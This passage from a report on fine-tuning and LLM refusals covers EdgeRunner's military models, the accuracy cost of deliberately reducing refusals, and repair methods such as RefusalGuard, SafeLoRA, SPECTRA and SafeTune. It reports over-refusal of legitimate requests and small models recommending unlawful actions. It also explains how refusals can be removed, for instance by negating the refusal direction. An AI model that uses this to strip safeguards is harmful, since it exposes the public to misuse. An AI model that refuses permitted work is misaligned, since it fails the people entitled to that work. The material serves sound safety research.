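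### Military tuning that left refusals intact

EdgeRunner built its main military model, EdgeRunner 20B, by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. The training data were 1.6 million records that language models had generated from military documents and websites, according to FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*. The 2026 study compared the two models on all three sets. These are the refusal rates, in percent:

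| Questions | gpt-oss-20b | EdgeRunner 20B |
|---|---|---|
| 221 by veterans | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| 1,047 by gpt-oss-120b | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 1,500 variations | 78.5 | 77.4 |

The difference on the veterans' set amounts to less than one question. The original model refused almost everything in the first two sets, so its refusals could have weakened somewhat without a visible change in the rates. A change would be easier to detect in the variations, where the rate fell by only 1.1 points, which could be chance.

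Domain adaptation can therefore leave refusals intact, whereas harmless training weakened Llama 2 Chat's refusals in the Princeton experiment. But the two results are not direct opposites, because the Princeton team tested harmful requests and EdgeRunner tested lawful ones. EdgeRunner did not report whether its model refused harmful requests as often as before.

The training settings may be part of the explanation. EdgeRunner made more than 40 full fine-tuning runs and got the best results with a learning rate of 0.000001 or lower and very large batches. The Princeton team's recommended rate was 20 times as high, and the team found that higher rates, and usually smaller batches, did more damage to safety. EdgeRunner chose its settings for accuracy. In one run with ten times the learning rate and smaller batches, the error rate on combat questions was about six times that of the final model.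 For this model, the low learning rate and large batches improved accuracy and probably also made training less likely to disturb refusals.

Another possible reason is that EdgeRunner formatted its training examples differently from the conversations the finished model would have. The company found that this did less damage to the model's reasoning, and it may have protected the refusals too. EdgeRunner did not test either explanation, and OpenAI's original safety training may have been harder to weaken than Meta's.

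### The Mistral version

A second military model, EdgeRunner Medium, behaved very differently, answering 63.7% of the veterans' questions and refusing 33.8%. The company built it by fine-tuning Mistral Small 3.2, an open-weight chat model with 24 billion parameters.

The study did not include the unmodified Mistral Small 3.2, so its results don't establish that military tuning removed refusals from the Mistral model but not from the OpenAI one. The tuning had very little effect if the original Mistral model already answered about 60% of requests, but a large effect if it answered only 20%. The first possibility is plausible, though not certain, because Mistral's earlier 7-billion-parameter chat model had fairly light safety training.

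EdgeRunner Medium answered 67.5% of a set of 1,047 questions, which EdgeRunner has offered to other researchers. A researcher with a suitable computer could run the original Mistral model on the same questions, with the same judge, to see what percentage it answered before the tuning.

### A model that matches GPT-5 and refuses

In October 2025, five months before the refusal study, EdgeRunner presented EdgeRunner 20B as a match for GPT-5 on military tasks. FitzGerald and colleagues compared the two models on four private tests, which covered combat arms (such as the infantry), combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. They ran each test at three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 12 comparisons. EdgeRunner 20B did statistically significantly better in three and GPT-5 in two, with no significant difference in the other seven.

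The company treated those seven as evidence of parity, but a small test can easily miss a real difference. At the medium reasoning level, the company counted the result on 446 medical questions as a tie, although EdgeRunner 20B's error rate was 32% higher than GPT-5's. The largest test, with 5,000 questions, provides better evidence. EdgeRunner 20B beat GPT-5 on it at the medium and high levels and lost at the low level. However, these questions came from a version of the process that generated the training data, which may have favoured EdgeRunner 20B even though the team removed overlapping examples.

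The tuning did little harm to general abilities. On six public tests, EdgeRunner 20B was significantly worse than gpt-oss-20b only in school mathematics at the low reasoning level.

None of these tests measured refusals, although the 2025 paper announced plans to measure them. The model did well on thousands of military questions but refused nearly all of the 221 that the veterans expected to cause trouble. A buyer who looked only at the accuracy results would not have known about the refusals.

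### What extra answers cost in accuracy

EdgeRunner then deliberately reduced the refusals of EdgeRunner 20B and tested a series of altered versions. The table shows how often some of them answered the veterans' questions and how their scores on other tests changed, in percent relative to EdgeRunner 20B:

| Questions answered | Ten military tests, average | Seven general tests, average | TruthfulQA |
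|---|---|---|---|
| 29.6 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −6.9 |
| 50.2 | −1.1 | −1.5 | −10.7 |
| 69.5 | −2.0 | −2.3 | −13.0 |
| 79.6 | −4.8 | −3.0 | −13.9 |
| 88.2 | −7.1 | −3.8 | −15.8 |
| 93.1 | −14.3 | −5.6 | −17.3 |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. If a model scored 60% on TruthfulQA, a relative fall of 13% would take it to about 52%.

As the model was altered to answer more questions, its scores on the military tests fell slowly at first and then faster. The company's main example answered 69.5% of the questions and lost only 2% on the military tests. That loss is small but probably real, since all ten scores fell. Going from 88.2% to 93.1% gained only about 11 more answers and doubled the loss on the military tests. More drastic changes lowered both the answer rate and the military scores, and the most heavily altered version answered 82.7% of the questions and lost 34.2% on the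 military tests.

Truthfulness declined much earlier than military knowledge. The version that answered 29.6% of the questions had lost nothing on the military tests, but its TruthfulQA score had already fallen by 6.9%, a drop that a developer who ran only military tests would have missed. A model that is more likely to comply may also be more likely to accept a false assumption in a question.

Scores also fell on subjects that have little to do with violence. The version that answered 93.1% of the questions scored 28.0% lower on Army personnel rules and 24.0% lower on maintaining the C-130 transport aircraft, but only 4.0% lower on cyber operations. The personnel test has just 76 questions, so its exact figure is uncertain. The researchers read cases that the original model got right and a heavily altered one got wrong, and found no major pattern. The altered model reasoned at the same length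 as the original but was wrong more often.

A public version of Gemma 3 12B that others had altered to refuse less showed similar losses. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, compared with 41.8% for the original, but scored 12.3% lower on the general tests. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that models whose refusals have been removed can behave significantly differently from the originals.

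### The case for military models that refuse less

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that military action is inherently violent and that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. In a dangerous situation, a refusal can delay a user who has no time to spare. They regard altering a finished chat model as a stopgap because it makes the model less accurate. As a long-term solution, they propose that a developer carry out all the later stages of training itself and leave out the examples that teach a model to refuse military questions.

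The study does not include a model built this way, so the claim that it would combine full accuracy with no refusals is untested. Park and colleagues provide some evidence that the approach is practical. They trained a military model from the base version of Qwen3-8B, and it averaged 64.7 on general tests, compared with 63.5 for Alibaba's chat version. A fairly small team can therefore do this without an obvious loss of general ability. But Park and colleagues report no refusal test, and the public instruction data they mixed in contain refusals, so their model may have learned to refuse anyway.

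FitzGerald and colleagues write that many safety behaviours "can and should be preserved", and that developers should drop only those that prevent soldiers from carrying out a mission. They list harassment, sexual material, deceptive content and the disclosure of personal information among the areas that safety training usually covers. They also want such models kept away from children and protected with strong security.

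This selective approach fits poorly with the study's stated goal of zero refusals. A military model should answer all of the veterans' questions, so a model that would also help plan a massacre could score 100%. EdgeRunner would need a second test made up of unlawful requests to show that a model still refuses the requests it should.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 requests for help violating the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Some models declined in a few words, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained its refusals 80% of the time. An explanation is more useful to an officer than a bare refusal because it shows which rule the plan would break.

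A model can also recommend unlawful actions without being asked to. In scenarios tested by Li and colleagues, small models suited to field devices did this at rates approaching 70%, while the leading closed models did it much less often. The study did not test EdgeRunner's models, but they are meant for similar devices. Reducing refusals would not correct bad legal judgement, and an officer in a hurry might act on the advice.

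### Who would get the answers, and who decides

EdgeRunner's models run on laptops without an internet connection, and Defense One reports that the company is working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships. An enemy who captures a laptop also gets the weights, and could ask the model the same questions about terrorism and weapons that its owner can.

It is debatable how much this would add to existing dangers. Anyone can already download DeepSeek R1, which answered more of the veterans' questions than EdgeRunner Medium did. Ordinary safeguards also fail often. In a pilot test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity, according to CTC Sentinel (2026). A stolen military model would be most dangerous if it contained information that public models lack. FitzGerald and colleagues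 accept that national security requires protecting even a model trained only on public data. Park and colleagues plan to release their model only to approved users, for research.

The Pentagon has shown interest in models that refuse less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a contract document the Pentagon released in a lawsuit describes OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract, then retracted that. The Pentagon now says the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

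Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. She also objected to private companies deciding what limits apply in war, because she considers that a duty of the state. Her objection applies to companies that remove refusals as well as to those that impose them, so it also covers EdgeRunner, whose staff decide which safety behaviours obstruct a mission.

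EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells an alternative to the models it criticizes. Its finding about EdgeRunner 20B is more credible because it is unflattering to the company's own product, but the comparison with other developers' models needs outside confirmation. EdgeRunner keeps the veterans' questions private, citing national security, and invites only US service members and civil servants to request an audit. It has offered other researchers the set of 1,047 machine-written questions, some of which a good model should refuse.

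## Methods for keeping or restoring safety after fine-tuning

Unlike EdgeRunner, which set out to make a model refuse less, most agencies that fine-tune a chat model will want to keep its refusals. They can do this by changing the training data, the training process, the finished weights or the system around the model. Most of these methods must start from a chat model, so they cannot be used for TRACLM.

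### Safety examples and data screening

The simplest method is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. In the Princeton experiment, this undid a little less than half of the damage that fine-tuning on Alpaca had done to GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety. Lisa, a more elaborate version, alternates between task examples and safety examples during training. Seth and colleagues compared it with other methods and found that Lisa and six others barely beat ordinary fine-tuning and did not carry over to other model families. These seven methods had average refusal rates of 22% or less.

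The examples also have to show the model which requests to answer. If a customs agency adds 500 refusals to its data, many of them about smuggling fentanyl, the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions fentanyl, including an officer's question about where smugglers hide it in a car. The agency would do better to pair each refusal with a similar but legitimate question and a full answer.

Screening removes openly harmful examples before training, but it cannot catch harmless examples that happen to weaken refusals. Work from 2026 found harmful effects from data that had passed screening. Risk scores based on a model's weights can find some of these examples, but an agency may not be able to drop them. The riskiest ones might, for instance, be inspection checklists that the agency wants the model to learn.

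### RefusalGuard

Another approach restricts what training can change. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) is designed to protect the part of a model's internal activity that produces refusals. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Before training, the software finds a few directions in these hidden states that are tied to refusing. Training then leaves the original weights frozen and learns small edits to the hidden states.

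If an edit changes the state *h* into *h̃*, the method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_task + λ ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

Here *P* keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, the double bars measure its size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The full version averages over tokens and adds up the layers.) Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and the first controlled refusals. An edit of (0.1, 3) would add 0.01λ to the loss, and an edit of (3, 0.1) would add 9λ. The model can therefore learn its task with little penalty as long as it barely changes the first number.

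Asif and Amiri tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with ordinary LoRA and with RefusalGuard. These are the results on three sets of harmful requests, in percent:

| Test set | Refused, LoRA | Refused, RefusalGuard | Top harmfulness rating, LoRA | Top harmfulness rating, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 65.0 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 24.0 |
| DirectHarm4 | 67.0 | 94.8 | 39.0 | 27.0 |
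| JailbreakBench | 62.0 | 95.5 | 43.0 | 25.5 |

In a separate experiment, the untuned model failed to refuse 7% of harmful requests. If that figure applies here, fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA on harmless medical questions eliminated almost a third of the model's refusals, and RefusalGuard prevented this loss. Medical accuracy was 77.5% with RefusalGuard and 79.2% with ordinary LoRA.

However, the safety figures conflict. With RefusalGuard, the model refused 96% of the AdvBench requests, yet 24% of its answers got the top harmfulness rating. At least 20% of the answers must therefore have counted as refusals and also received that rating. The paper doesn't explain this, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

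The penalty itself does seem to improve safety. In another test on the same model, 41% of harmful requests succeeded with λ at zero, 12% at 0.1 and 7% at 0.5. As λ rose, the average task score fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then to 74.9%.

### SafeLoRA

An agency that has already trained a LoRA adapter can repair it afterwards. Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the idea that the difference between a chat model and its base model shows where the safety training went. For each adapted matrix, the method calculates

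V = W_chat − W_base

and treats the directions in *V* as the safety subspace. Let *BA* be the change that LoRA learned and *P(BA)* its projection, the part of the change that lies in that subspace. The repaired matrix is

W′ = W_chat + P(BA) if sim(BA, P(BA)) < τ

W′ = W_chat + BA otherwise

where sim is a similarity score and τ is a threshold that the engineer chooses.

For example, if a change consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and the safety subspace is the first axis, the projection is (3, 0). The cosine of the angle between the change and its projection, a common similarity score, is 3/5, or 0.6. The method replaces (3, 4) with (3, 0) if the threshold is 0.7, but leaves the change alone if the threshold is 0.5.

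SafeLoRA needs no safety examples or further training, but it needs the weights of both the base and chat versions, so it won't work if the developer published only one. It would also fail to correct a change that exactly reversed the safety training, such as (−3, 0) in the example, because that change lies entirely in the subspace. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report that models tuned on purely malicious data stayed about as safe as the original.

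### The Canadian comparison

The National Research Council's second study put SafeLoRA through the same tests as ordinary LoRA. For each method, the table shows the copy with the highest task accuracy. The figures are percentages, and harm is the harmful-response rate:

| Model | Task | LoRA accuracy | LoRA harm | SafeLoRA accuracy | SafeLoRA harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mathematics | 35.8 | 11.2 | 32.7 | 7.2 |
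| | Science | 55.4 | 10.8 | 47.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 68.5 | 6.9 | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| | Science | 74.1 | 3.6 | 69.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | 72.8 | 8.5 | 79.1 | 6.9 |
| | Science | 75.3 | 14.2 | 76.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Mathematics | 76.8 | 7.0 | 81.6 | 5.9 |
| | Science | 77.7 | 5.7 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

SafeLoRA reduced harm in six of the eight cases. In the other two, which were the two 8B models on science, it increased harm and reduced accuracy. SafeLoRA always reduced accuracy on Llama, but it improved accuracy in three of the four Qwen cases, which the study does not explain.

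Vishnubhotla and colleagues also selected the SafeLoRA copy with the lowest harm, a choice that could greatly reduce accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, it reduced harm from 3.2% to 2.5% but also reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 49.7%. The study does not include a LoRA copy selected for low harm, so comparing the safest SafeLoRA copy with the most accurate LoRA copy would unfairly favor SafeLoRA.

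SafeLoRA's largest apparent gain came after multiple-choice training, when Qwen3 4B had a harm rate of 48.7% with LoRA and 5.8% with SafeLoRA. Much of that difference may be due to fewer one-letter replies of the kind that misled the judge, since the researchers found that SafeLoRA reduced such incoherence on Llama.

### Restoring the refusal direction

In November 2026, two teams published methods for restoring safety to a fine-tuned model by changing its weights without any training. Both methods build on the finding that a direction in a model's hidden states largely controls whether it refuses a request.

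Chhabra and colleagues call their method SPECTRA. It runs harmful and harmless prompts through the original chat model, averages the hidden states for each group and subtracts one average from the other. This gives a set of candidate directions, one for each layer and token position. The software keeps a candidate that causes refusals when added to harmless prompts and suppresses them when removed from harmful ones. It then writes this direction, *r*, into a weight matrix *W* of the tuned model:

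W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Π keeps the part of the matrix's output that is most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength. If the matrix originally produced the output *h*, it now produces

h′ = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

The size of the push towards refusing therefore depends on the request. If rᵀΠh is 20 for a harmful request and 2 for a harmless one, an α of 0.1 adds 2 units of refusal to the first and 0.2 to the second.

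The effect depends on which model the direction comes from. In a trial on a medical version of Llama 2 with a simpler form of the update, the original model's direction cut the success rate of GCG jailbreaks from 31% to 4%, while the tuned model's direction cut it only to 25%.

Chhabra and colleagues repaired the five models whose weaknesses they had measured. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after. The last column is the change, in percentage points, in how often the model refused 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions:

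| Model | Own field, before | Own field, after | GCG, before | GCG, after | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, medicine | 28.8 | 11.6 | 31 | 6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, law | 17.0 | 6.5 | 66 | 43 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, finance | 8.5 | 7.0 | 62 | 47 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 20.0 | 5.4 | 36 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 71.8 | 7.0 | 66 | 1 | +1.3 |

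The method used no safety examples from medicine, law or finance, yet it reduced harmful answers in all three. The effect was largest on Gemma's finance version, which also had the largest drop in performance, with its score on a reading test falling from 91% to 86%. Llama's finance version gave two fewer harmful answers to 142 finance requests. Medical exam scores did not change.

The researchers adjusted the strength separately for each model, so a new model might do less well at first. Their test of wrongful refusals is also easy to pass because Alpaca instructions rarely look dangerous. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a repaired medical model would still answer a doctor who asks which dose of a drug is lethal.

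### One patch for many models

Han and Takahashi, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, designed their Safety Direction Adapter for organisations that download models tuned by others. The software extracts a safety direction *v* from the original chat model once, then applies it to any model tuned from the same original:

W′ = W + λ v vᵀ W

If *v* has length 1 and λ is 0.2, the update strengthens the model's existing signal along *v* by 20%. An engineer can store the update as a small LoRA adapter and remove it if it causes trouble.

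Han and Takahashi tested the adapter on 20 public models, including two base versions. Their tests of wrongful refusals used harmless requests that look dangerous, which is closer to what an investigator would ask. The table gives the average change in percentage points. For the first two measures and for general ability, a positive number is an improvement:

| Models tuned from | Number | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | Wrongful refusals | General ability |
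|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | +4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | +7.6 | −2.5 |

With the adapter, the average safety score of the small Llama models rose from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original chat model's 55.8, but three of the eight models did worse overall. Wrongful refusals increased in every group, most of all at 27 billion parameters, where the rate rose from 58.9% to 66.5%.

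The choice of harmless prompts for calculating *v* strongly affected the side effects. For one of those three models, wrongful refusals rose by 4.8 points with the original prompts but fell by 1.2 points with Alpaca instructions. The exact figures are uncertain because all three judge models agreed on only 22.4% of the answers, and relying on a single judge could change a measured safety gain into a loss.

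### SafeTune

In September 2026, Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs released SafeTune, a software library for auditing tuned models and trying different repairs under the same conditions. It measures a model's task accuracy and its refusals on seven sets of harmful requests before tuning, after tuning and again after a repair.

The team first fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, making 16 combinations of model and data. The average refusal rate fell in 15 of them. Training on mathematics lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, and training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 points for Qwen3 4B and 64.5 for Llama 3.2 3B, so an agency can't predict how much the refusal rate will fall from the subject of its data.

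The team then compared three kinds of repair. A weight patch called task arithmetic adds part of the difference between a safety-trained model and its base. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning and removes the part of each training step that conflicts with safety. Negative preference optimisation trains the finished model to make a supplied set of harmful answers less likely. These are the average refusal rates, in percent:

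| Model and training data | Original | Tuned | Weight patch | SafeGrad | Negative preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

The patch takes seconds and was enough when the damage was small, but the slower methods did better when the damage was large. Each figure comes from one run, so small differences mean little. Several repaired models refused far more often than the originals, and Seth and colleagues warn that a higher refusal rate may include indiscriminate refusals.

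The strength of a patch matters as much as the choice of method. After full-strength task arithmetic, the medical version of Llama 3.2 3B refused only 13.5% of harmful requests, and its medical exam score fell to 20.7%. With calibrated settings, a patch called SafeMerge raised refusals on HarmBench from 57.5% to 72.0% and kept the exam score at 53.1%. But Chhabra and colleagues found that SafeMerge raised refusals of harmless Alpaca instructions by 11 to 19 percentage points across their five models. Another method they compared with their own made models refuse nearly everything, which suggests that they tuned the competing methods less carefully than their own.

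Results also depend on the test. One medical version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Studies also disagree about how SafeLoRA affects task performance. In SafeTune's comparison, it raised the mathematics score of a tuned Llama 3.1 8B by about nine points, while the Canadian team found a slight loss. SafeTune used one fixed training recipe and the Canadian team chose the best of 20 copies, so SafeTune's starting model had more room to improve.

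A repair can also miss the harm that matters most in an agency's work. Seth and colleagues tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but it refused none of the prompts that invited unlawful discrimination, and 95.8% of its answers to those prompts cited characteristics such as sex or religion. After the best repair, it refused 97.5% of the general requests but still showed bias in 83.3% of the lending answers. These lending percentages are rough, since they are consistent with a test of only 24 prompts. An office that decides on benefits or visas would need its own test for discrimination, because general refusal tests would not reveal it.

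### Safety prompts and filters

A safety prompt takes minutes to write and does not change the model's weights. However, it worked for Yu and colleagues' Llama agent but not for their Mistral agent, and it can make a model refuse requests it should answer, as happened with Llama 2 Chat. It also depends on the tuned model's ability to follow the prompt, which tuning may have weakened too.

A filter is a separate model that checks the request, the answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. Fine-tuning the main model cannot damage the filter's weights. Some filters, such as Llama Guard, also label the type of risk, so a bomb disposal unit could allow answers about explosives and still block those about child abuse.

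The same software often serves as both filter and judge model, so filters make the same mistakes as judges, such as flagging harmless one-letter replies. Seth and colleagues used a filter in their lending system but reported no separate figures for it, so its contribution is unknown.

Even a fairly accurate filter can block mostly legitimate work when harmful requests are rare. Suppose an office receives 10,000 requests a month, 20 of them harmful, and its model gives harmful answers to two of those. A filter that catches 80% of harmful answers will stop one or two. If it also blocks 1% of legitimate answers, staff will lose about 100.

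### Choosing between two tuned versions

The customs agency has now tuned a chat model on its regulations and case summaries. Version A uses ordinary LoRA, and version B applies SafeLoRA to the same adapter. Before training, the agency decided not to release any version with a harmful-response rate above 6%. These are its results:

| | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to 500 task questions | 61% | 82% | 79% |
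| Harmful answers to 600 harmful requests | 4% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Refusals of 300 legitimate questions about smuggling | 12% | 6% | 17% |

Version A is the most accurate and the least likely to refuse an officer, but its harm rate is over the limit. Its lead in accuracy is only 15 questions out of 500, which could be chance. The difference in harmful answers, 54 against 27, is much less likely to be chance.

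If officers ask 400 legitimate questions about smuggling each month, version B will refuse about 68 of them and version A about 24. If finding each answer elsewhere takes ten minutes, the extra 44 refusals add about seven hours of work a month. The agency can accept that for office work, so it releases version B there, but not to officers at the border, who may have a lorry waiting.

The agency could also lower SafeLoRA's threshold, which would leave more of the original adapter unchanged, and look for a version that wrongly refuses fewer requests. It should then test that version on new requests, because it would have used the old ones to choose the threshold. A higher limit on harm might have been reasonable if only a few vetted investigators would use the model, but the agency should have set that limit before seeing that version A would pass.

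### Deliberate removal

These methods help people who want to keep a model safe, but they cannot stop someone who has the weights from removing its refusals. When Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples, fewer than 1% of AdvBench requests succeeded with RefusalGuard, compared with 70.5% with ordinary LoRA. RefusalGuard works only if the person training the model chooses to use it. It could help a company that tunes models for customers on its own servers, because the company controls the training.

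The same mathematics can also remove refusals. Setting λ to −1 in Han and Takahashi's formula deletes the signal along *v*, which earlier researchers have shown effectively makes a model comply. Han and Takahashi therefore propose releasing their adapters in stages, after a review of possible misuse. SafeTune's licence forbids using the library to weaken the safety of deployed models, but this restriction has the same limits as Meta's licence for Llama.

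Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering. One such method, TAR, was among the seven that did only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning in SafeTune's comparison, which used harmless training data rather than a deliberate attack.
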